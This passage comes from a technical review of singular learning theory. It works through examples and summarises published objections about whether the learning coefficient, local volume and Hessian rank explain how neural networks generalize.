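| Tolerance ε | Area of the bowl | Area of the valley |
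|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.3 | 0.028 |
| 0.0001 | 0.063 | 0.0028 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00063 | 0.00028 |
| 0.0000002 | 0.00013 | 0.00013 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.0000063 | 0.000028 |

The areas are equal at a tolerance of about 2 × 10⁻⁷, or roughly 5 million samples if ε = 1/n. The exact integrals, 628/n for the bowl and 0.251/√n for the valley, cross at 6.3 million. Below that sample size, the bowl has more posterior weight under a uniform prior, although its λ is 1 and the valley's is ½. With 10,000 samples, the lower exponent adds 4.6 nats to the valley's relative log weight, but the prefactor adds 7.8 nats to the bowl's, so the bowl has 25 times the weight. The Hessian trace (0.02 in the bowl and 100 in the valley) ranks them correctly at this sample size, but λ does not.

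If a network had 100 independent pairs of directions like these, the crossover would still be at 6.3 million samples, but the bowl's advantage at 10,000 samples would rise from 3.2 nats to 322. If the valley's length were 10, the crossover would drop to about 63,000 samples, but neither λ nor the Hessian at a point on the valley floor depends on that length.

The free energy formula holds as n goes to infinity, but a phase transition compares free energies at a finite n. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that theory alone may not settle whether using the formula this way is valid for a given system. In their analysis of the toy model, they put the volume of each region into a constant and note that such constants can matter when n is small.

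### Local volume and the exchange about dimension

Scherlis and Belrose measure the size of the region itself, which they call the local volume. The region includes every point that can be reached from the trained weights along a straight line without changing the network's output probabilities too much. They usually limit this change to an average relative entropy of 0.01 nats. They define the region's size as its probability under the distribution from which the initial weights are drawn, so the size is always finite.

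Unlike λ, which is a rate in the limit of small tolerance, local volume is measured at a chosen tolerance. It also applies to networks that are not at a minimum of the loss, because the relative entropy is always zero at the starting point. Scherlis and Belrose wanted to compare largely unrelated networks, such as one that generalizes and one that doesn't, and the overall scale of the volume matters for that comparison.

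In an online discussion after the paper appeared, its authors said that local volume measures the constant term of the free energy, while λ measures the coefficient of log n. Strictly, the logarithm of a volume at a fixed ε is about log c + λ log ε, so it combines the two. They asked why singular learning theory discards the scale. A defender of the theory replied that the scale hardly matters in the limit, because a three-dimensional set of minima, however small, takes up more of the prior than a two-dimensional set of any size. The defender conceded that this advantage is finite when computers store weights with finite precision, so a prefactor could outweigh it, but only if the prefactor were extremely large.

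The reply was that this argument needs infinite data, and that with finite data the prefactor is less important than the exponent only by a factor of 1/log n. Hessian eigenvalues also tend to follow a power law, with no clear gap between curved and flat directions, so a basin's dimension is not sharply defined. It is therefore doubtful that a 301-dimensional ball is bigger in any useful sense than a 300-dimensional ball with a much larger radius.

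A calculation with cubes supports the reply. Let one set of minima be a cube with 301 flat directions of length 1, let another be a cube with 300 flat directions of length s, and let every remaining direction have curvature 1. With n = 10,000 samples, the additional flat direction multiplies the first cube's posterior weight by √(n/2π), or about 40. The second cube has equal weight when s³⁰⁰ is about 40, which requires sides only 1.2% longer than the first cube's. With a million samples, the sides must be 2.0% longer.

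Finite precision doesn't change the conclusion. A weight stored as a 32-bit number has about 8.4 million possible values between 1 and 2, so an additional flat direction of length 1 there multiplies the number of settings by at most 8.4 million. Sides that are 5.5% longer offset even that factor. The defender was right that the prefactor has to be large, but small differences in length make it large when they are multiplied over hundreds of directions.

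The practical usefulness of local volume is less clear. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image network of 3.4 million parameters with an added loss term that rewarded poor performance on held-out images. At the end of training, its local volume was smaller than that of a normally trained network, as they had predicted. But it had been larger for much of training, until the order reversed at around 30,000 steps. At about that point, the loss on the images used for the added term diverged strongly from the loss on the ordinary validation images.

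EleutherAI, the research group behind this work, later measured local volume in small networks with various activation functions and depths. Networks with larger weights or more layers did not have smaller volumes at the start of training, although the group had expected more complex functions to have smaller volumes. On modular addition, networks with two different activation functions had similar volumes, but networks with one of the functions grokked more often. In a 2025 follow-up, EleutherAI found that local volume was not competitive at detecting misaligned models or anomalous data, and said it had no plans to pursue the method. These results count against local volume as a practical measure, but they don't test whether the exact volume determines posterior weight.

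### An exponent for each tolerance

The two positions in the exchange concern the same curve, V(ε). Plotted with logarithmic axes, its height at a given tolerance is the total volume and its slope is

λ(ε) = d log V / d log ε.

The learning coefficient is the limit of this slope as ε goes to zero. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) proposed stopping at a finite ε instead. They wanted to count the parameters that matter to what a network computes. They regard a trained network as an algorithm plus some noise, so parameter settings that differ only by that noise should count as equivalent, but in the limit only exactly equivalent settings do.

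They also replaced the training loss with a behavioural loss, the average squared difference between the outputs of the altered network and those of the original. Two networks can have the same training loss while computing different functions, and the behavioural loss distinguishes them. It serves the same purpose as the relative entropy in local volume. The effective parameter count is then 2λ(ε), with λ(ε) calculated from the behavioural loss. They call the choice of ε an open problem and suggest the variation between training runs with different random seeds as one possible scale.

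Their example is the loss c²w² + w⁴ with small c. Both terms equal c⁴ at w = c, so the slope changes around ε = c⁴. The paper puts the change at c^(1/4), apparently by mistake. For c = 0.1, this is the loss 0.01w² + w⁴ from the section on estimation.

| Tolerance ε | λ(ε) for 0.01w² + w⁴ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.26 |
| 0.0001 | 0.36 |
| 0.000001 | 0.50 |

The estimator λ̂ returned about 0.30 for this loss with 10,000 samples, which is the value of λ(ε) at ε = 0.0006. There is an exact relation behind this. Leave out sampling noise, and let V measure volume with the Gaussian weight that keeps the sampler near the solution. Since V′(t) = λ(t)V(t)/t, integrating by parts gives

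λ̂ = ∫ λ(t) V(t) exp(−nβt) dt / ∫ V(t) exp(−nβt) dt.

Perfect sampling therefore gives a weighted average of λ(ε) over the tolerances the sampler reaches. This average equals the learning coefficient only if λ(ε) has levelled off at those tolerances.

One can also recover the volume from the slopes. Integrating the definition gives

log V(ε) = log V(ε₀) − ∫ λ(t)/t dt,

where t runs from ε up to a larger tolerance ε₀. If ε₀ is large enough to take in the whole region, V(ε₀) is the volume of the region and the integral supplies everything else. The prefactor is thus a record of how fast the basin shrank at larger tolerances.

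Suppose that the bowl and the valley each lie in a region of area 1 with high loss outside it. The valley starts to shrink when ε falls below 12.5, while the bowl fills its region until ε reaches 0.0016. By then the valley's log volume has fallen by 4.5 nats and the bowl's has not changed. Below 0.0016, λ(ε) is 1 for the bowl and ½ for the valley, so the bowl's log volume falls twice as fast, and the two volumes are equal at ε = 2 × 10⁻⁷. Between those two values of ε, the valley has the lower λ(ε) although the bowl is larger, because λ(ε) measures how fast each volume is shrinking, not how large it is.

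Scherlis and Belrose suggest calculating the integral for real networks by thermodynamic integration. This method obtains the volume from runs of a sampler such as SGLD at a series of temperatures, since the sampler does not give a volume directly. Physicists obtain an entropy from a heat capacity in the same way. Scherlis and Belrose expect the method to be more accurate than their own estimator, but much slower.

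If the Hessian's eigenvalues follow a power law, λ(ε) may not level off at any practical tolerance. For example, a quadratic bowl with a million directions whose curvatures fall as 1/i² (1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on) has an exact λ of 500,000. With γ = 1, the formula for quadratic basins gives a λ̂ of 78 when nβ is 10,000 and 785 when nβ is a million. It gets close to 500,000 only when nβ is far above 10¹². At any realistic sample size, the number of directions that count as curved depends on the tolerance, as the critics of counting dimensions argued.

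Measurements by Scherlis and Belrose seem to contradict this picture. When they varied the cutoff, the slope was consistent with d/2, the value for a bowl with curvature in every direction, both for Pythia 31M and for the image network at cutoffs from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻². Published values of λ̂ are far below d/2. Scherlis and Belrose think the discrepancy comes from either their use of relative entropy, which is less degenerate than the training loss, or the Gaussian prior, which limits how far flat directions extend. The prior is an unlikely cause, because a direction whose width is fixed by the prior adds nothing to the slope.

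The slope may instead come from the estimator, which follows random lines from the trained weights and records how far each one goes before leaving the region. Suppose 100 of 1,000 directions have curvature 1 and the others have none. Nearly every random line has about a tenth of its squared length in the curved directions, so it leaves the region at a distance of about √(20ε). The estimated volume is then proportional to ε^500, although the true λ is 50. Most of the volume lies along lines with almost no component in the curved directions, and random sampling almost never picks those lines.

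Scherlis and Belrose favour flatter directions when they sample, which raises their estimates. But the distances along each line still scale as √ε unless the line runs far enough for the prior to cut it off. They treat their basic estimate as a lower bound and say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the true volume. A slope of d/2 is therefore weak evidence that these basins are curved in every direction.

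### What the rank of the Hessian allows

Estimating λ(ε) takes a lot of sampling, while standard linear algebra gives the Hessian's eigenvalues. In a post called *The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient* (Bushnaq, 2024), the first author of the interpretability paper worked out how closely the rank r determines λ:

r/2 ≤ λ ≤ r/2 + (d − r)/4 = (d + r)/4.

Muta and Imaizumi prove the lower bound, which was already known. The curved directions contribute r/2, and the rest of the loss can't lower the total.

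The upper bound comes from a small box around the minimum with sides √ε in the r curved directions and ε^(1/4) in the others, which has volume ε^(r/2 + (d−r)/4). Inside the box, the squares of the curved coordinates are at most ε. Cubic terms in the flat coordinates alone can't occur, since they would make the loss fall below the minimum on one side. The next terms are fourth powers of flat coordinates and products of one curved coordinate with two flat ones, and both are of order ε. The excess loss throughout the box is therefore at most a constant times ε, so V(ε) can't shrink faster than the box's volume.

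In the original version of the post, each flat direction could contribute up to a third. Dmitry Vaintrob pointed out that this limit could be lowered to a quarter. Bushnaq adds that if all the third- and fourth-order terms involving the flat coordinates vanish, the contribution is at most a sixth. Checking this for a large network takes a lot of computation, because the number of such terms grows quickly with their order.

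For a network with a million parameters, the bounds are as follows.

| Rank r | Lower bound on λ | Upper bound on λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 250,250 |
| 500,000 | 250,000 | 375,000 |
| 990,000 | 495,000 | 497,500 |

Bushnaq concludes that the eigenvalues can give a good idea of λ, especially when few of them are zero. They do in the last row of the table, but networks typically resemble the first row, where the upper bound on λ is 500 times the lower bound. The bounds often can't show which of two minima has the lower λ. For example, a minimum of rank 100,000 has a λ between 50,000 and 275,000, so its λ could be lower than that of a minimum of rank 1,000.

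Both bounds are the best possible for a given d and r. Minimally singular minima attain the lower bound, λ = r/2, and w⁴ attains the upper bound, λ = (1 + 0)/4 = ¼. λ can also lie between the bounds. In *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*, Kurumadani (2024) considers a mixture of two coins, each tossed twice. The three parameters are each coin's chance of heads and the first coin's share of the mixture. If the true distribution comes from a fair coin, the Hessian has rank 1 at the point where both coins are fair and have equal shares, and the bounds there are ½ and 1.

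The exact value is ¾. Changing the average chance of heads raises the loss quadratically, which contributes ½. Moving the two chances apart while keeping their average fixed raises the loss only as a fourth power, which contributes ¼. The shares have no effect when both coins are fair, so they contribute nothing. The upper bound is ¼ too high because it counts the shares as a quartic direction.

Graziani removes part of that slack for polynomial networks. If the architecture has g independent continuous symmetries, such as rescaling, and the minimum uses every hidden unit, the upper bound falls to (d − g + r)/4. This helps only with symmetries of the architecture, and handling other flat directions still requires information beyond the second derivatives. In Graziani's earlier example, the network computes ba^s x^s and the true output is zero. The Hessian at a = b = 0 is zero for every s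 ≥ 2, so the bounds are always 0 and ½, while λ is 1/(2s). *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (2024) obtains exact values for some models by combining the rank of the Fisher information matrix with higher terms of the Taylor series, but only under linear independence conditions and when a single parameter gives the true distribution.

In practice the rank also depends on a cutoff. Bushnaq suggests counting an eigenvalue as zero if it is too small to matter at the chosen tolerance, but the proof covers only exact zeros and the limit of small ε. For 0.01w² + w⁴ at a tolerance of 0.01, ignoring the small curvature gives an upper bound of 0.25, slightly below the actual λ(ε) of 0.26. The error is far larger for the bowl with curvatures falling as 1/i², because a cutoff would discard hundreds of thousands of tiny curvatures that all count towards the exact λ.

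## Objections to using singular learning theory for real networks, and the replies

Critics doubt that λ would explain generalization even if researchers knew it exactly and could ignore the prefactor. Some of the theory's developers partly agree.

### Low λ and simple functions

Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argues that the theory doesn't explain why networks generalize. Many functions that fit the training data predict badly on new data, so something must make training favour those that predict well. In a Bayesian learner, this preference comes from the prior and the parameter-function map, which assigns a function to each setting of the weights. Watanabe's theorems hold for almost any prior and any analytic map, so in Skalse's view they can't be used to distinguish a learner that favours simple functions from one that favours complicated ones. They show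 that the posterior concentrates where λ is low, but concluding that the functions there are simple requires a separate assumption.

Skalse's example is a polynomial of degree 4 with 15 parameters. The coefficient of x⁴ is a single parameter, the coefficient of x³ is a product of two, and so on down to the constant term, which is a product of five. The constant function 1 and x⁴ both fit the single data point (1, 1). Whichever function is the true one, each of the five coefficients contributes ½ to λ, so λ is 5/2 for both. Skalse is therefore slightly wrong to say that x⁴ has the lower λ because more parameters can vary without changing it. The multiplicity m is 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant, so the region around x⁴ is larger in the limit, but only by a factor that grows as (−log ε)⁴.

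Lau and colleagues answered with a cleaner example, and it supports Skalse's point. Their model has one parameter w between 0 and 1:

f(x, w) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x),

where f₁ is a simple function such as the identity and f₂ is a random lookup table. If f₁ is the true function, the best parameter is w = 1. The error near it is about 8(1 − w) times the difference between the two functions, so the loss is quadratic and λ = ½. If f₂ is the true function, the best parameter is w = 0, the loss grows as w¹⁶, and λ = 1/16.

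If the mean squared difference between f₁ and f₂ is 1 and ε = 0.0001, the region around the lookup table has width 0.56 and the region around the identity has width 0.0013. A uniform prior therefore gives the lookup table about 450 times as much probability. The objection applies equally to flatness and to λ, because curvature gives the same ranking, with a second derivative of 128 for the identity and 0 for the lookup table.

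Lau and colleagues concede Skalse's main claim. They describe λ as a measure of how complex a function is for a particular model to implement, and they agree that a bias towards low λ is, by itself, a tautological explanation of why networks prefer simple functions. But they conjecture that λ might track simplicity across a broad class of architectures, because the weights of a real network seem to work more like a program's source code than like a dial between two ready-made functions. They leave this to future work. Linear networks fit the conjecture, since their λ is lower for the zero function than for a map of full rank. However, a low λ for simple functions helps only if the functions behind real data are simple in the same sense.

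Patrick Foré of the University of Amsterdam disputed one of Skalse's premises, arguing that the theory does take the parameter-function map into account, since λ depends on the map as well as on the true distribution and the prior. He added that λ/n gives the Bayesian generalization error in the limit. Both points are correct, and they narrow the objection. The theorem applies to every map, but someone has to work out λ for a given architecture and task before the theorem can be used to draw conclusions about them.

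Skalse's own explanation faces a similar difficulty. Skalse argues that the probability of drawing a function at random falls exponentially with its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it, and that SGD roughly samples from the weights that fit the data, which makes λ unnecessary. A commenter on Skalse's post pointed out that a bound of this kind holds for any map that is itself simple to describe, including polynomial fitting. The bound limits how probable complicated functions can be but doesn't guarantee that the useful simple ones are probable, so it doesn't explain why networks do better than polynomials.

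In the same discussion, Murfet separated two questions. The first is how a model with so many parameters can generalize at all, given that criteria such as BIC penalize models for having more parameters. Murfet thinks singular learning theory comes close to answering this. The second is why neural networks in particular generalize on natural data. Murfet said the theory offered no deep reason for this, since it reduces the question to why networks have low λ on such data, which was also unexplained. Skalse replied that this was exactly the criticism. At the time, Murfet instead saw the theory's value in understanding phase transitions and emergent structure. In *Simple versus Short* (2024), Murfet called the content of the complexity measure "quite mysterious", but showed that in one setting the measure favors programs that correct their own errors as they run.

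Murfet also said that a complete answer to the question about large models would still need a justification for the infinite-data limit, a link between SGD and the posterior, and some assurance that relatively finite variance holds. Murfet thinks only experiments can settle whether the limit is useful, and cites the toy model of superposition as an encouraging case. As noted earlier, the close agreement in that experiment depends on an inconsistent factor of ½.

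### Singularities that a small change removes

Vaintrob (2025), in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, accepts Watanabe's theorem and is willing to treat training as Bayesian, but questions whether real networks ever reach the regime the theorem describes.

A small change to the loss can remove an exact singularity. For example, the loss w⁴ has λ = ¼, but adding a small multiple of w or w², positive or negative, leaves only minima with positive curvature, where λ = ½. Real losses contain many small terms like these because networks only approximate the functions they learn and computers store weights with finite precision. An idealized singular loss can therefore describe a network well at practical tolerances and still have the wrong λ.

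The theorem also keeps the number of parameters d fixed while the number of samples n goes to infinity. Small errors can add up over many directions, and Vaintrob warns that in the worst case the number of samples needed grows exponentially with some power of d. Vaintrob grants that such worst cases often don't occur in practice, so the argument rests largely on two examples.

Vaintrob's first example is a study that analyses Bayesian learning of modular addition with mean-field theory, which treats each hidden unit as responding to the average effect of all the others. To leading order, each unit's incoming weights behave like an independent draw from one fixed distribution, and the network's output is approximately correct because the units' errors average out. Each unit then contributes the same fixed amount to the free energy. That contribution is an integral over the distribution and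 needn't be a rational number, whereas λ always is. According to Vaintrob, experiments confirm the predictions, which hold for any n below some exponential in the number of units. In a wide network, that covers every practical sample size.

The irrational value is weak evidence by itself, because at a finite tolerance the slope λ(ε) can take any value even when its limit is rational. More importantly, the calculation predicts the free energy without referring to the neighbourhood of any particular minimum. It also suggests another interpretation of the grokking experiments by Cullen and colleagues, where λ̂ grew linearly with the number of hidden units. A fixed contribution from each unit would produce that growth, just as their formula for λ does.

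Vaintrob considers the other example, matrix factorization, more damaging. It approximates a weight matrix W by a product of two trainable matrices, as in low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method for training or compressing part of a network. The Bayesian prediction depends only on the singular values of W, which measure how strongly it stretches vectors along perpendicular directions. If some of them are exactly zero, the theory gives a λ that reflects the lower rank. In trained networks, however, most of the singular values roughly follow a power law i^(−α), with α between about 0.3 and 0.5, so they become small without reaching zero. Applying the theory then requires choosing a cutoff and setting the singular values below it to zero. Vaintrob reports that this gives the wrong free energy even to first order, and the wrong growth with n.

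As a rough example, suppose W has 1,000 singular values, the i-th equal to i^(−½). The 100th is then 0.1 and the 101st is 0.0995. In units where the loss is the squared error of the product, a singular value s is effectively zero when n is well below 1/s² and clearly nonzero when n is well above it. A cutoff after the 100th value would therefore need n to be both well above 100 and well below 101, which is impossible. The 900 discarded values also make up 31% of the sum of squares, which is too much to ignore.

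The post omits most of the mathematics behind this example, so it is hard to check how general the failure is. Vaintrob also mentions two possible replies to the objection. The part of the spectrum that departs from the power law might matter most, or factorization might be a poor model of Bayesian learning in other networks.

Exact symmetries survive small changes to the data. If the correct output of the two-weight network changes from 0 to a small number δ, the loss changes from a²b² to (ab − δ)². The crossing disappears and m falls from 2 to 1, but rescaling still produces a curve of minima, and λ is still ½. Vaintrob calls the contribution of such symmetries small, but it isn't small in linear networks. With two 100 × 100 matrices, changing the target slightly from zero to a full-rank matrix raises λ from 3,750 to 5,000, which is still half of d/2.

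For ReLU networks, Vaintrob's description is accurate. Lau and colleagues' MNIST network has 2,048 hidden units, each with one rescaling symmetry. These symmetries lower λ by only 1,024 from d/2 = 931,845. Leaving aside weights attached to pixels that are blank in every image, λ would be about 930,800 if the loss curved even slightly in every other direction. The estimate λ̂ was about 1,000. An estimate so far below the exact λ could still be informative, but not as a measurement of it.

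### A heat capacity without a singularity

Vaintrob proposes that researchers keep measuring λ̂ but stop attributing its value to singularities. λ̂ is a heat capacity, which can be measured for a loss of any shape. The quadratic bowl with a million curvatures falling as 1/i² has no degenerate direction, yet λ̂ was 78 at nβ = 10,000. That number correctly describes how the loss responds to temperature, but it does not come from a singularity with λ = 78.

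Vaintrob praises much of the experimental work called singular learning theory, including a paper with Nina Panickssery in which λ̂ tracked the description length of both the memorizing and the generalizing solutions that networks found for modular addition. Vaintrob would describe such results in terms of free energy, heat capacity and susceptibility (how strongly an average responds to a change in the data), without assuming that an expansion around a singular point explains them.

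A possible reply is that the terms that destroy an exact singularity are too small to affect the estimates. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, develop this idea for models that predict how a text continues. They arrange the probabilities of each continuation in a matrix and decompose it into patterns, which they call modes. For instance, if one token is always followed by a second, and the second never follows anything else, the pair forms a mode whose singular value is the square root of the pair's probability. Dropping the modes whose singular values fall below a cutoff leaves an effective distribution without the rarer patterns.

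Chen and Murfet prove that λ̂ is nearly the same for the true and the effective distribution under certain conditions. The main condition is that, anywhere the sampler goes, the model's gradients and log-probabilities hardly respond to the modes that the effective distribution drops. The true loss could then lack an exact singularity that the effective loss has, and λ̂ would still be nearly the same for both. The inverse temperature β sets the resolution of the estimate, because a higher β brings in rarer patterns. The result might also explain why estimates look stable in language models whose weights aren't at a minimum of the population loss, since those weights may be closer to a minimum of the effective loss.

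The theorem also requires γ, the strength of the pull towards the trained weights, to exceed nβM, where M is a bound on the curvature. The experiment on the language model Pythia-6.9B uses nβ = 10 and γ = 300, so M would have to be below 30. The paper reports finding no measurements for large transformers, but cites a largest eigenvalue of 150 for a small ResNet. Halving nβ and doubling γ would raise the limit on M to 120.

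This requirement makes the pull stronger than the loss in every direction, a drawback the paper doesn't discuss. On a quadratic bowl, each curved direction then contributes less than ¼ to λ̂ instead of ½, so the theorem covers only estimates below half the exact λ. The paper also argues that the gradients' insensitivity is plausible but doesn't measure it.

The result only partly answers Vaintrob. It explains how λ̂ can be stable under small changes that alter λ, but it doesn't prove that the effective loss has a singularity, or that λ̂ equals the learning coefficient of that loss. If the modes of natural text follow a power law, choosing a cutoff raises the same difficulty as in the matrix example.

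### SGD as a tempered posterior

Skalse doesn't object to the theory's Bayesian assumption, because experiments had found gradient descent to be similar to Bayesian sampling. Murfet thinks the difference between the two is probably larger than Skalse believes, and Lau and colleagues say that the role of λ in a learner's inductive bias has been established rigorously only for Bayesian learning. The comparison calls for caution because SGD never moved to the solution with the most posterior mass in the toy model of superposition, and because gradient noise can push weights towards a low Hessian trace without lowering λ.

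In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) try to connect the two by treating late training as diffusion through a porous material, with the low-loss regions as the pores. In ordinary Brownian motion, the distance from the start grows as time to the power ½. In a porous material, dead ends slow the movement, so the exponent is lower. They write it as d_s/(2λ), where the spectral dimension d_s describes how quickly the process spreads through the volume it can reach.

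If the diffusion coefficient D is constant within a region and the process settles down, the density of the weights there is proportional to exp(−L_n/D), with a friction constant set to 1. The likelihood is exp(−nL_n), which is the same density raised to the power nD. So SGD would sample a tempered version of the posterior, with a temperature that depends on the local λ through

D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s),

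where ξ is the length scale at which one averages over the landscape.

They fitted the predicted drift to three small language models and three image networks, with an r² of at least 0.98 in each. These fits support slow, power-law drift but not a particular role for λ, because d_s was calculated from the slope of the fitted line, and any other value of λ would have fitted equally well with a different d_s. The paper also predicts that d_s is never greater than λ, but with d_s obtained this way, that only means the exponent is at most ½. In the image networks the exponent was at most 0.004, so ten times as many steps would increase the displacement by about 1% or less. A correlation on MNIST between the average λ̂ and the total displacement is more relevant evidence for λ, because it doesn't depend on the diffusion model.

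To compare SGD with the posterior, they trained many identical small networks on an artificial data set with two crescent-shaped classes. They used SGLD to approximate the posterior, grouped the solutions into clusters, and compared how often each method ended in each cluster. SGD solutions concentrated at low λ̂, and SGD favoured one cluster more than the posterior did. After tempering with ξ = 0.5, the two distributions nearly matched, with a relative entropy of 0.009.

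That match is encouraging, but Hennick and De Baerdemacker chose ξ by checking which value made the theory fit the SGD results. The value they chose, 0.5, also conflicts with their interpretation that diffusion is faster where λ is small. The formula implies this only if ξ is above 1, and with ξ at 0.5 it implies that diffusion is slower there.

The theory assumes large batches and an approximate steady state, which SGD may not reach. It also doesn't cover adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which are standard for language models. The experiments give some support to a tempered posterior in one small setting, but the evidence from larger networks concerns only how far the weights move.

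### The theorem's conditions on real data

Relatively finite variance is the hardest of the theorem's conditions to check, because doing so would require knowing the population loss near its minimum and whether all the best parameters make the same predictions. The deep linear networks that Lau and colleagues used to test λ̂ satisfy the condition by construction, since a network of the same kind generated the data, but it isn't guaranteed to hold in their image and language experiments.

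Lau and colleagues reply that Watanabe's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and that one can relax most of them case by case without losing the main conclusions. The local version of the theory also requires the condition to hold only inside a ball around one minimum. In the earlier example with two optimal means, 1 and −1, a small ball around either one excludes the other, so the condition holds there.

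It can still fail inside a single ball. Suppose a model predicts two numbers, w and w²/2, each with normal noise of variance 1, and the true means are 0 and 1. No value of w gives both means. The squared distance from the truth is

w² + (1 − w²/2)² = 1 + w⁴/4,

so the excess loss is w⁴/8, and the volume law gives λ = ¼. But the predictions change in proportion to w, so the mean square of the log-likelihood ratio is about w². Near zero this is far larger than the mean, w⁴/8, which violates the condition.

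Noise now has a large effect. With 10,000 samples, if the sample mean of the first number is one standard deviation above zero, the best fit moves to w ≈ 0.27, where the total training loss is about 20 nats lower than at w = 0. The predicted penalty of ¼ log n is 2.3 nats at this sample size, and the difference in loss outgrows it because it increases as n^(1/3). Even measured from the loss at the best fit, the penalty grows as ⅓ log n rather than ¼ log n.

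This failure is as fragile as the singularities that Vaintrob criticizes. If the second true mean is 0.99 instead of 1, the excess loss gains a term of 0.005w², the condition holds, and λ is ½. But with the same one-standard-deviation noise, the theorem's bounded remainder approaches −50 nats as n grows, and ½ log n doesn't reach 50 until n is about e¹⁰⁰. (Measuring from the training minimum, as BIC does, removes the −50 nats.) So when the condition only narrowly holds, the theorem can be true but uninformative at any realistic sample size.

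Wang and Yang's finite-sample bound doesn't remove this problem, because it rests on a similar condition.

Skalse also questions the requirement that the loss be analytic, which ReLU networks don't meet. Skalse's example is the loss min(|w_1|, |w_2|), whose minima form the same cross as those of w_1²w_2². When both weights are restricted to between −1 and 1, the part of the low-loss region where both are below 0.1 in absolute value makes up 55% of that region for w_1²w_2² at ε = 0.00000001, and its share approaches 100% as ε falls. For Skalse's loss the share stays at 10%, so the crossing never dominates the posterior. Skalse isn't much troubled by ReLU units on their own, because analytic functions can approximate them closely. But an analytic approximation of this loss would be flatter at the crossing than the loss itself, and with unlimited data that small difference would determine where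 the posterior concentrates.
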